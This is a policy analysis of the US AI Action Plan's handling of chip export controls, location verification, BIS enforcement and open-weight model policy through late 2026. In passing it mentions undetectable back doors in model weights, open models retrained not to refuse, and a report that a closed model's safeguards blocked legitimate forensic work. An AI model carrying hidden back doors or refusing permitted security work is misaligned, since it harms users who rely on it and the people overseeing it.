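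FAI's pilots and IFP's lower limits had also lost much of their legal basis before the plan came out. FAI had wanted to run its pilots under the Diffusion Rule, and IFP had wanted to close a gap in it. In May 2025, the government announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Winston & Strawn's *US asks for input to shape global AI strategy* (2025) noted. The plan's drafters could still have designed a new scheme, but they could no longer add a condition to the old one.

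Supporters of location verification still welcomed the recommendation. Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) quoted Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, who said it aligned closely with the Chip Security Act, which he had helped introduce that May. Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought exploring location verification could already include working with Nvidia to test it on the company's chips in high-risk countries.

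### Cost, trust and back doors

Industry groups objected to making location checks compulsory. In a July letter to Congress about Foster's bill, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others called the tracking requirements "burdensome". They asked for a full review of technical feasibility first, as Transformer reported. FAI and IAPS wanted a similar study, so the two sides were closer on the next step than their rhetoric suggests.

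The direct costs seem small. IAPS estimated in its report that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cited a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually, so the two estimates can't describe the same network. Even the higher one is small compared with the $1 billion of chips smuggled in three months, and renting existing cloud servers as landmarks could cost less. Neither estimate includes the sales that chip makers fear losing.

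Critics also doubted that companies could meet the bill's 180-day deadline, because major chip redesigns usually take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, according to the company's documentation. If so, a software update might be enough, and IAPS thought the update might take only six months.

The trade associations wanted proof that the technology works at a global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because nobody can prove a system works globally without deploying it. A pilot in a few countries, as FAI proposed, would be a sensible way to address this problem.

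A more serious problem is that foreign customers may not trust chips that report to an American server, and could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia responded that they contain no back doors or "kill switches" for turning them off remotely. Supporters answer that a delay check needs neither a back door nor a kill switch. It gives only a rough location and doesn't expose the data that the chip is processing. IFP wanted any security feature to protect privacy and avoid insecure back doors and kill switches.

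This is a good reply about delay checks alone, but customers have reason to wonder what features might follow. IFP's list of possible later features included licences that a chip would need to keep working. The full text of IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* discussed a future in which regulators could remotely lock chips in restricted locations. Foster originally planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

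A more cautious revision of the bill, described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, ruled out features that disable a chip without due process and left more invasive measures for later study. That should reassure some buyers, although a future Congress could change the law.

Supporters also make a commercial case. In June 2026, three companies told congressional leaders that reliable verification would increase chip sales and speed up export approvals, Sputnik reported. All three develop location technology, so they would benefit from a mandate. The argument is still plausible if the government offers something in return, as IFP proposed. Without easier access to exports, chip makers would bear the costs of a mandate but miss the commercial benefit.

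### Progress by December 2026

The administration has moved slowly on location verification. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, confirmed that the government was exploring it, according to the CAIS Action Fund. As of early December 2026, location verification was still not a general requirement for exported chips.

The government also continued to enforce export controls by means other than location checks. Besides the Justice Department's charges in March, the Commerce Department announced in June 2026 that it had closed a possible loophole for exports through third countries to places under an American arms embargo. Two months after the plan's release, CNAS (2025) had complained that enforcement mostly punished past violations instead of uncovering smuggling routes in advance.

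The government also relaxed some of the controls that location checks would help enforce. In January 2026, BIS began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of normally refusing them, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Legal sales should reduce the demand for smuggled H200s, but Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips are still banned. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the government still cares about limiting China's access to chips.

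Chip makers have made more technical progress. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) described a basic prototype for the H100 and said Nvidia had confirmed that it was developing a system that measures communication delays between chips and Nvidia's servers. This is a big step towards what FAI wanted to study. But the company that sells the chips would also be checking whether they had been diverted, so BIS would need access to the raw results or its own landmark servers.

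The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, remained publicly doubtful in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Foster has an interest in the answer, but his account fits with Nvidia's development work.

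As drafted, Foster's bill would allow, instead of delay checks, inspections of facilities or formal statements from companies, which would suit data centres that are not connected to the internet. Statements would be the cheapest option but the least effective against smugglers, who already lie about where their chips are going.

In November 2026, lawmakers were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott had been the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three export-control bills. These are probably the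 same three, in which case location verification could become law before the administration has published the results of exploring it.

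## Limits on the H20 chip and money for enforcement

Location checks could help catch chips that China isn't allowed to buy, but in March 2025 Nvidia could still legally sell China the H20, a chip it had designed for that market. IFP and FAI both asked the government to restrict it. The administration did so in April but reversed that decision in July, days before it published a plan that doesn't name any chip. In 2026 the administration approved sales of a more powerful chip to China.

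### Why memory speed matters

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until it predicts its training data well. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference. Training takes so much arithmetic that developers spread it over thousands of chips. Inference takes far less per answer, but a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. The chip often finishes its arithmetic before the next parameters arrive, so memory speed limits how fast the model can answer.

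Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second. Suppose a model takes up 70 gigabytes and serves one user at a time. Dividing the bandwidth by the size of the model gives the greatest possible number of tokens per second. The bandwidth figures here come from the Institute for Progress:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
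| Best Chinese chip in March 2025 | 1.6 | 23 |
| IFP's proposed limit | 2.0 | 29 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 48 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 57 |

IFP wrote that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which roughly matches its advantage in memory bandwidth. But the difference depends on the workload. When a busy service processes many users' requests together, each read of the model's parameters from memory serves all of them. Arithmetic speed then matters more, and the H100 can do about seven times as much arithmetic per second as the H20.

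### The argument for restricting the H20

American rules already restricted chips that calculate very fast, such as the H100. They also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, when it was sold as a separate component. Neither rule covered slower chips with this memory built in, such as the H20.

IFP thought this gap was becoming more important. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 give better answers when they use more computing power per question. Developers also train new models partly on text generated by existing ones. A country with plenty of inference chips could therefore use them to develop frontier models as well as to serve customers.

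IFP wanted BIS to put the H20 in the same export category as the H100. One way would be to restrict any data centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory if its total memory bandwidth exceeded 2 terabytes per second. American companies could still have sold China chips slightly better than its own. But once Chinese firms can make a chip with 2.5 terabytes per second, a fixed limit stops American firms from selling something China already has, and IFP did not propose a way to update it.

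The Foundation for American Innovation also cited the rise of reasoning models, but asked BIS to list two products by name, the H20 and the newer B20. Naming products makes clear what is covered, but a company can easily avoid the restriction by redesigning and renaming a chip.

The request fits awkwardly with IFP's objection to blanket bans and its plan to exempt chips with security features from other controls. IFP proposed no such exemption for inference chips. It quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that funding had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on high-end chips was. IFP evidently believed that the controls were working well enough to justify their drawbacks.

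### From the April restriction to the July reversal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 March 2025 | FAI and IFP ask for controls on the H20 |
| April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia says the government has promised to grant licences |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the plan |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China |
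| 13 January 2026 | BIS announces case-by-case review of H200 exports |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the chips |

The April decision was close to what IFP wanted. According to Nvidia, the licence requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, so BIS had accepted that memory bandwidth could be a reason to control a chip's export.

The July reversal drew criticism the week the plan came out. Transformer quoted Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, who said the sales would risk national security "all in favor of one chipmaker's near-term profits". Transformer also cited a report that Nvidia would struggle to make more H20s quickly, which led Tao Burga to point out that more chips for China would mean fewer for the United States.

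### What the plan leaves open

The plan's section on chip exports, as AGORA reproduces it, calls denying adversaries access to advanced AI computing "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security", but otherwise deals only with enforcement. It sets no threshold for "advanced" and doesn't mention inference or memory bandwidth. An official could cite it to support a ban on the H20, or could argue that the H20 isn't advanced enough to be covered.

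Another section calls on allies to adopt American controls and "not backfill", meaning that they shouldn't sell China what American firms are barred from selling. It suggests pressuring them with secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. Allies might find this harder to accept from a government that had just agreed to let its leading chip company sell more to China.

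### Sales of the H200

The H200 is from the same generation as the H100 and has faster memory. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the decision into effect. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS would no longer refuse licenses by default for chips under certain limits on processing power and memory bandwidth. The bandwidth limit is 6.5 terabytes per second, more than three times the limit IFP had proposed.

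Under the rule, Chinese buyers must have export compliance procedures that include screening their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). The chips must also pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan, and the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

The Wilson Center found in August 2026 that the administration had not yet made major revisions to Biden-era controls on advanced chips. That is accurate if it means the list of controlled products, since the H200 still needs a licence, but the chance of getting one had changed a great deal. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more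 than 879,000, about a quarter.

These approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it says have military backing.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Colette Kress, who had just taken over from Jensen Huang as Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had no current plans for further shipments and did not explain why.

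### The case for selling and the case against

Chip sales to China help Nvidia pay for research. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Supporters of the sales also argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, because developers who build on Nvidia's products have less reason to buy from Huawei. The Center for Data Innovation had made a related argument in its submission. According to Just Security, the center wanted simpler export licensing and considered the existing controls reactive.

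Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that the administration also said the chips were generations behind the latest technology. This is true, but the chips China can make for itself are a more relevant comparison. An old Nvidia chip can still be a large improvement on those, particularly for inference.

Much of the opposition came from the president's own party. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to China, the Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". His AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify Congress of chip exports to China and would let Congress block them. The committee voted 42–2 that month to advance the bill, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

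FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, disputed the claim about dependence, arguing that American chips ease China's shortage and so give it time to finish switching to domestic ones. Beijing's limits on imports support this view, since they can let Chinese companies use some American chips while keeping a market for Chinese chip makers. The limits also reduce the harm that opponents feared from the sales, at least for now.

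### Money and staff for BIS

Limits on chips depend on BIS to enforce them, and the bureau's weakness was one of the few points on which the submissions broadly agreed. Most of the submissions that Just Security reviewed recommended strengthening it. As an example of the problem, IFP cited a single shipment of smuggled AI chips worth almost twice the bureau's enforcement budget.

IFP asked Congress to grant the extra $32 million that BIS had requested for the 2025 fiscal year, which it put at about a quarter of the price of one F-35 fighter. Failing that, BIS could charge fees for some export licences, which would not add to the deficit. FAI wanted roughly $25 million a year for five years to replace the bureau's outdated computer systems. New systems would help analysts find smugglers and speed up licences for honest exporters. Transformer quoted an anonymous aide to the House Foreign Affairs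 Committee who called the bureau's computer systems "a legitimate national security threat".

FAI also wanted more technical experts and inspectors. It counted two Mandarin speakers at BIS, two inspection officers for all of China and one for the rest of Southeast Asia. Partner countries could lend staff to the regional offices. Even a small increase would matter, since one more officer would double the number in Southeast Asia.

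The plan does not cover the bureau's budget or staff, although it gives the Commerce Department more enforcement work alongside the intelligence agencies. Lawmakers were trying to raise the budget in January 2026, Axios reported, and Congress increased it for that fiscal year.

More money would not change what the administration chooses to enforce. In July 2026, Reuters reported on a hearing at which Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to an export control list since October. He called it the longest such gap in more than a decade and accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip.

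### Rewards for whistleblowers

IFP and FAI both wanted to pay people who report chip smuggling. FAI proposed setting the reward as a percentage of the resulting fine. For example, if an employee of a server distributor reported smuggling that led to a $100 million fine, a 20% award would be worth $20 million. IFP proposed letting BIS keep part of the fines it collects in a fund to compensate whistleblowers, modelled on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

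This is a cheap way for a small agency to learn what happens inside companies, and senior executives may not be able to supply the same information. In December 2026, the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* that Huang could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to a customer called Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling to the company. Someone at Nvidia presumably had this information.

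Because the rewards would be tied to fines, the scheme would be most useful against distributors and server makers with assets to lose, since smugglers' shell companies can disappear before they pay. BIS would also need staff to investigate the tips. IFP's other proposal was for Congress to allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues a violator and keeps part of the penalty, as the False Claims Act already allows. This would reduce the need for BIS staff because private lawyers would do much of the work, though some would probably sue exporters over paperwork errors.

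The plan includes neither idea, and both would need an act of Congress. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling.

### Remote access through cloud services

A Chinese company can rent thousands of restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre, train a model on them over the internet and download the result. Because no chip enters China, controls on shipments do not apply. FAI wanted the government to treat this kind of remote access as an illegal export when the provider was in one of the many countries the Diffusion Rule placed between close allies and adversaries. It cited the Remote Access Security Act, a bill from Republican congressman Michael Lawler.

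The plan has no instruction on remote access. The House passed Lawler's bill in January 2026, and lawmakers introduced a softer bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. The act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

A BIS (2026) rule restricting remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

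The rule achieves most of what FAI wanted, but it controls the chips that make the access possible, while FAI would have made the access itself an export. The word "significant" leaves room for small rentals, and a company could try to split a large rental among several data centres. A front company with no formal Chinese parent might also fall outside the rule.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of smuggling risk, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. FAI had singled out Malaysia and Singapore as suspected smuggling routes and wanted to spare American users. The rule also restores older licence requirements for other countries. FDD had reported in July that the Commerce Department admitted that suspending the Diffusion Rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence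 for more than a year.

| Request | The plan's wording | Grade for the plan | What the government did by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the H20 and similar inference chips | No chip or limit named | Absent | Contrary: it agreed to license the H20 and then approved H200 sales |
| Give BIS more money and technical staff | Nothing | Absent | Congress raised the budget for 2026 |
| Reward whistleblowers and allow private lawsuits | Nothing | Absent | Senators introduced a bill on rewards |
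| Treat remote access to chips as an export | Nothing | Absent | Weakened: licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" access |

### Parts for chip-making machines

The plan does call for one specific new export control, on the sub-systems of chip-making equipment, and tells the Commerce Department to develop it. The United States and its allies already restrict many complete machines, such as the ones that print circuits onto silicon, but not many of the parts inside them. A Chinese manufacturer that can't buy a finished machine may be able to import its pumps, valves or optics and build its own.

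It is unclear who suggested this. IFP and FAI did not, since their export proposals covered finished chips, access to them, and BIS's capacity. Another of the 721 organizations IFP counted may have asked for it, or the idea may have come from inside the government. It could matter more in the long run than a limit on the H20, because China's need for American chips depends on how well it can make its own.

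The control would also be hard to design. Many components have ordinary industrial uses, and Japanese and European firms make some of the most important ones, so American rules would achieve little without their governments' cooperation. The Wilson Center found no major revision of the controls on chip-making equipment by late August 2026, and FDD was still urging Congress that summer to tighten them.

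## Support for open-weight models

The plan encourages developers to publish their models' weights, as did submitters as different as Stanford University and the free-market R Street Institute. It does so even though export controls are meant to keep advanced chips from China, and published weights are available to everyone, including Chinese companies. The submitters were less clear about whether to make an exception for models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. IFP asked for one, but the plan doesn't include it. By the summer of 2026, the AI industry was divided over a similar question.

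### What users gain

Users can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, whereas a closed model requires them to send each question to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. A small firm can retrain the model for a narrow task, and a researcher can examine its internal workings or repeat an experiment years later on the same version. *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download, added that these models can run in "air-gapped" environments, meaning computers with no connection to outside networks.

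The AI Alliance (2025), a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, argued that open models also push prices down because closed developers have to compete with a free product. The Institute for Progress cited estimates that open-source software has added $8.8 trillion in value for its users, and that start-ups would spend about 3.5 times as much on software without it. Both figures are for ordinary software, which volunteers can write in their spare time. Nobody trains a frontier model that way, so the supply of strong open models depends on a few rich companies choosing to give them away.

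### Why a release is permanent

The developer of a closed model can make it refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers, close their accounts and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Suppose a developer discovers a month after release that its model can plan a working attack on a power station. The developer can block those requests the same afternoon if the model is closed. If it is open, the developer can delete its own copy, but thousands of others exist, and some of their owners may already have trained them not to refuse.

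Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies, conceded that modified versions of open models are difficult to trace or reverse. But it argued that openness can still make AI safer, as it did with software, because more people can look for flaws.

The comparison with software only partly works. A programmer can read source code line by line, but weights are billions of numbers, and IFP noted that nobody has a reliable way to detect a back door in them. Outsiders can run more experiments on an open model than on a closed one, but if they find a flaw, the developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

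### What the submissions asked for

IFP began with an exception to its support for open-weight models. Some models have abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology that help attackers much more than defenders, and IFP wanted those models kept secure from adversaries. It did not say who would decide which models qualified or what legal authority the government would use.

IFP wanted the government to support all other American open models. In the month before it wrote, people had downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times from Hugging Face and DeepSeek's about 15 million times. IFP worried that Chinese models could carry back doors or propaganda, and that governments and infrastructure operators would be slow to replace them because their purchasing takes a long time. But it doubted that the United States could simply lock in its own models as the world standard,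 because most users can switch models easily and public goods such as open datasets help foreign developers too.

Prizes avoid part of that problem because an agency can limit them to Americans and pay only for success. Agencies have been able to run them since the America COMPETES Act of 2010. IFP cited the Vesuvius Challenge, which produced an open model that reads carbonized ancient scrolls from CT scans. It proposed prizes for open models for scientific uses such as drug discovery. It also proposed prizes for general-purpose open models that are reliable, have low potential for misuse even after release, and come with "positive proof" that they contain no back doors.

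The general-purpose prize would be much harder to win. If nobody can reliably detect back doors, proving that a model has none would be a research breakthrough. Judges could test for misuse by trying to retrain a model to do harm, but even if they failed, a more skilled attacker might succeed.

IFP's other proposal was free or subsidized hosting for open-weight models on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers computing power, data and software from government and industry. A small laboratory may not be able to afford to keep a server running for a model that others use only a few times a month, but on the NAIRR many rarely used models could share the same chips.

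The Foundation for American Innovation proposed "Open Source Diplomacy", which would give AISI an explicit mandate to promote exports. AISI would audit the training code and data of American open-weight models for back doors and contamination, then attest that the models are safe to use in critical infrastructure. The 280 members of AISI's consortium would become "de facto embassies" for AI built to American standards. The AI Alliance's submission of the same day cited an article by Ben Brooks and Michelle Fang with "open-source diplomacy" in its title, so that phrase was not the foundation's own.

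FAI's proposed certificate would suit the slow buyers IFP described, because it would give a foreign power company a reason to choose an American model and keep it. But many developers publish only the weights, and AISI could not audit code and data they withheld. An office with a duty to promote American models would also have a motive to overlook their faults, and foreign buyers would know that. FAI did not ask for any limit on releases.

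Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2025) opposed broad restrictions, arguing that they would isolate American developers and leave more of the world dependent on Chinese models. It supported "targeted safeguards" against misuse, research on secure ways to share models, and better tracking in place of rigid liability rules. Among the other promoters, these safeguards came closest to IFP's exception, but the term could cover anything from a usage guide to a ban on particular releases. The institute also asked for full funding of the NAIRR.

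The AI Alliance wanted federal agencies to prioritize open models whenever feasible. It also asked for a law making the National AI Research Resource permanent and for no export controls on open models. The R Street Institute called for restraint in regulation, arguing that burdensome rules harm open systems more than closed ones. This is plausible, since a volunteer project has no compliance department and can't supervise its users. The Center for Data Innovation wanted support for open-source AI in emerging markets to counter China's influence. It also asked the AI Safety Institute to develop evaluations for use after deployment, when an open model's weights would already be public.

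Among the safety groups' requests, the Center for AI Policy's call for mandatory national security audits of advanced AI had the most direct bearing on releases. An audit could stop a dangerous open model only if it took place before the weights were released. The group had gone further in *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights*, a separate comment to the Commerce Department's telecommunications office (NTIA), which asked the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Future of Life Institute's proposed moratorium on systems that might escape human control would presumably have covered both open and closed models.

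### What the plan adopted

The plan's arguments for open models closely resemble those in the submissions. According to AGORA's copy of the text, open models help start-ups, academic researchers and organizations with sensitive data, and they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. The plan says that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should create a "supportive environment".

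Only one of the five recommended actions mentions open models. Under it, NTIA would bring interested groups together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them. Another calls for a new national strategy for AI research. The other three concern access to computing power, two through the NAIRR and one through a financial market.

Companies that need a lot of computing power often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers, which most academics and many start-ups can't afford. In a spot market, a university laboratory could instead rent 500 chips for a weekend at that day's price. In a forward market, it could agree in January on the price of using them in June. Although these markets would help a start-up building a closed model just as much, they would make open models more useful, since the weights are free but the chips to run and retrain them are not.

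| Request | The plan's wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid broad restrictions on open models | "Create a supportive environment for open models" | Adopted |
| Award prizes for American open models | Nothing | Absent |
| Host American open models free on the NAIRR | "Increase the research community's access" to computing and models | Weakened |
| Fund the NAIRR fully or make it permanent | "Build the foundations for a lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability" | Weakened |
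| Have AISI vouch for American open models abroad | Nothing | Absent |
| Support open models in emerging markets | Open models "could become global standards"; no programme | Weakened |
| Give priority to open models in federal purchasing | Nothing | Absent |
| Keep models with dangerous capabilities secure | Nothing; release is "fundamentally up to the developer" | Absent |

The grade for hosting is generous, because the plan strengthens the NAIRR but doesn't call for it to host models. The grade for the exception could be harsher, because the plan lets developers decide whether to release even dangerous models, and a strict reader might call that contrary to IFP's request. But IFP never said that the government should make the decision, and a developer can choose to keep a dangerous model closed.

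### Computing power a year later

In its August 2026 audit, the Wilson Center reported that the NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. The students came from all 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. These figures measure access to the NAIRR. They don't measure whether anyone finds American open models easier to use.

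The government has not created the market for computing power. Private firms have made a start. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to set up platforms for financing AI infrastructure built on Nvidia's products. If the agreements become final, they will probably help companies that want to borrow money for chips more than a laboratory that needs a few hundred chips for a weekend.

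American diplomats have promoted open models. At a 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, linked them to sovereignty, privacy and customization, according to the Wilson Center. FAI's proposal makes the same case for the models but would also have them certified, which the diplomats' pitch lacks. CAISI's main reports on open models have covered Chinese ones, which may discourage people from using those models but doesn't assure them about American ones.

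### The dispute of 2026

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies in a letter urging policymakers to promote open models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models, signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories.

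The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and give start-ups and researchers more computing power. A year earlier, the plan had promised to improve access to computing, so the companies evidently thought there was still a lot to do. They also had commercial reasons to sign, since Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model and cloud companies can rent out the servers.

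Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that a ban on Chinese ones would mainly protect American AI companies from competition, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse them. The Wilson Center's description of Amodei as holding that open models are inherently unsafe is hard to reconcile with this post.

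Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but wanted to exempt less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. This is more specific than IFP's exception because it includes a way to identify dangerous models. It would also suit Anthropic, which already tests its models and sells only closed ones, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

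The sharpest disagreement was over whether wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's signatories thought defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate new threats. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave an example when the company launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of firms that wants regulators to support open models. He wrote that during an intrusion at Hugging Face, closed AI had "blocked essential forensics" and an open-weight model had helped contain the attack. The Next Web reported that the open-weight model came from Z.ai, a Chinese company outside the alliance. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon had signed the letter but were not among the alliance's 37 founding members.

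The Hugging Face case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder legitimate security work. Opening the weights is only one remedy. A developer could also give vetted defenders a less restricted version of a closed model, but the defenders would then depend on the developer's approval in an emergency.

Amodei's counterexample was biology. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well, as it did with Covid vaccines. Nobody has shown that current open models can provide this help. But a company can often repair a software flaw in days, and that difference in speed is a good reason not to assume that what holds for software also holds for viruses.

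### Washington's response

The government did not restrict open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release would exempt open models. They could come under review later if their capabilities jumped, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an account of American media reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

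The exemption for open-weight models follows from the plan's aim of creating a supportive environment for them, and there was a case for it while the best closed models were clearly more capable. But it means that open-weight models get less scrutiny than closed ones, even though only closed models can be recalled after release. A later review would also have to begin before the more capable model was released, and the government might not know about the jump in capability until the release.

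Later in August, the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, the list included cryptocurrency but not open-weight AI. The omission restricts nobody, but it seems inconsistent with the plan's claim that open models have "geostrategic value".

As of mid-October, the administration had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a more selective response that combined limits on government purchases, support for domestic open models and technical defences against distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing it on an industrial scale.

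### Whether tests would come in time

One could argue that the plan doesn't need an exception for dangerous open models because government tests will reveal the danger in time. Closed models usually gain new abilities first, so if CAISI finds that one of them can help make a weapon, officials have time to prepare before open models catch up.

There might be only a few months before open-weight models match the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in October. If developers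 cooperate, testing closed models before their release under the June 2026 executive order could add up to 30 days.

The argument is fairly good for cyberattacks, because six or seven months is enough time to fix many software flaws. It is much weaker for biology, where Amodei expected defences to take years.

Open models also need their own tests because their strengths sometimes differ from those of earlier closed models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 when its weights were already public. The British and American study of Kimi K3 came out before the weights were due, but an early test protects people only if someone can act on the result, and the testers had no power to delay a Chinese company's release.

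Stanford HAI and R Street were right that American restrictions don't stop Chinese developers, and Amodei acknowledged that mandatory testing would need China's participation to be effective. This is a strong objection to broad restrictions, which would burden every American open model while better Chinese ones remained available.

The objection is weaker against IFP's narrow exception. If an American company published the weights of a model with the most dangerous capabilities today, it would eliminate the months of warning that the rest of the plan depends on. The exception would not affect most American developers for now, because their open models are well behind the frontier. It would matter most if a leading laboratory decided to publish its best model, and the plan leaves that decision to the laboratory.

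## Federal research on interpretability and security

Back doors are hard to detect, so anyone who runs an open-weight model has to trust whoever trained it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wanted the government to fund research that could change this, along with work on more secure chips and software. The plan took up the research on understanding models and assigned it to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, but did not specify a budget. DARPA opened the programme to universities in June 2026 and does not appear to have announced any awards by early December.

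### Looking inside a model

A language model turns a question into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic until it produces an answer. Anyone who has the weights can record all these numbers, but they come without labels. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers represent and how they lead to the answer.

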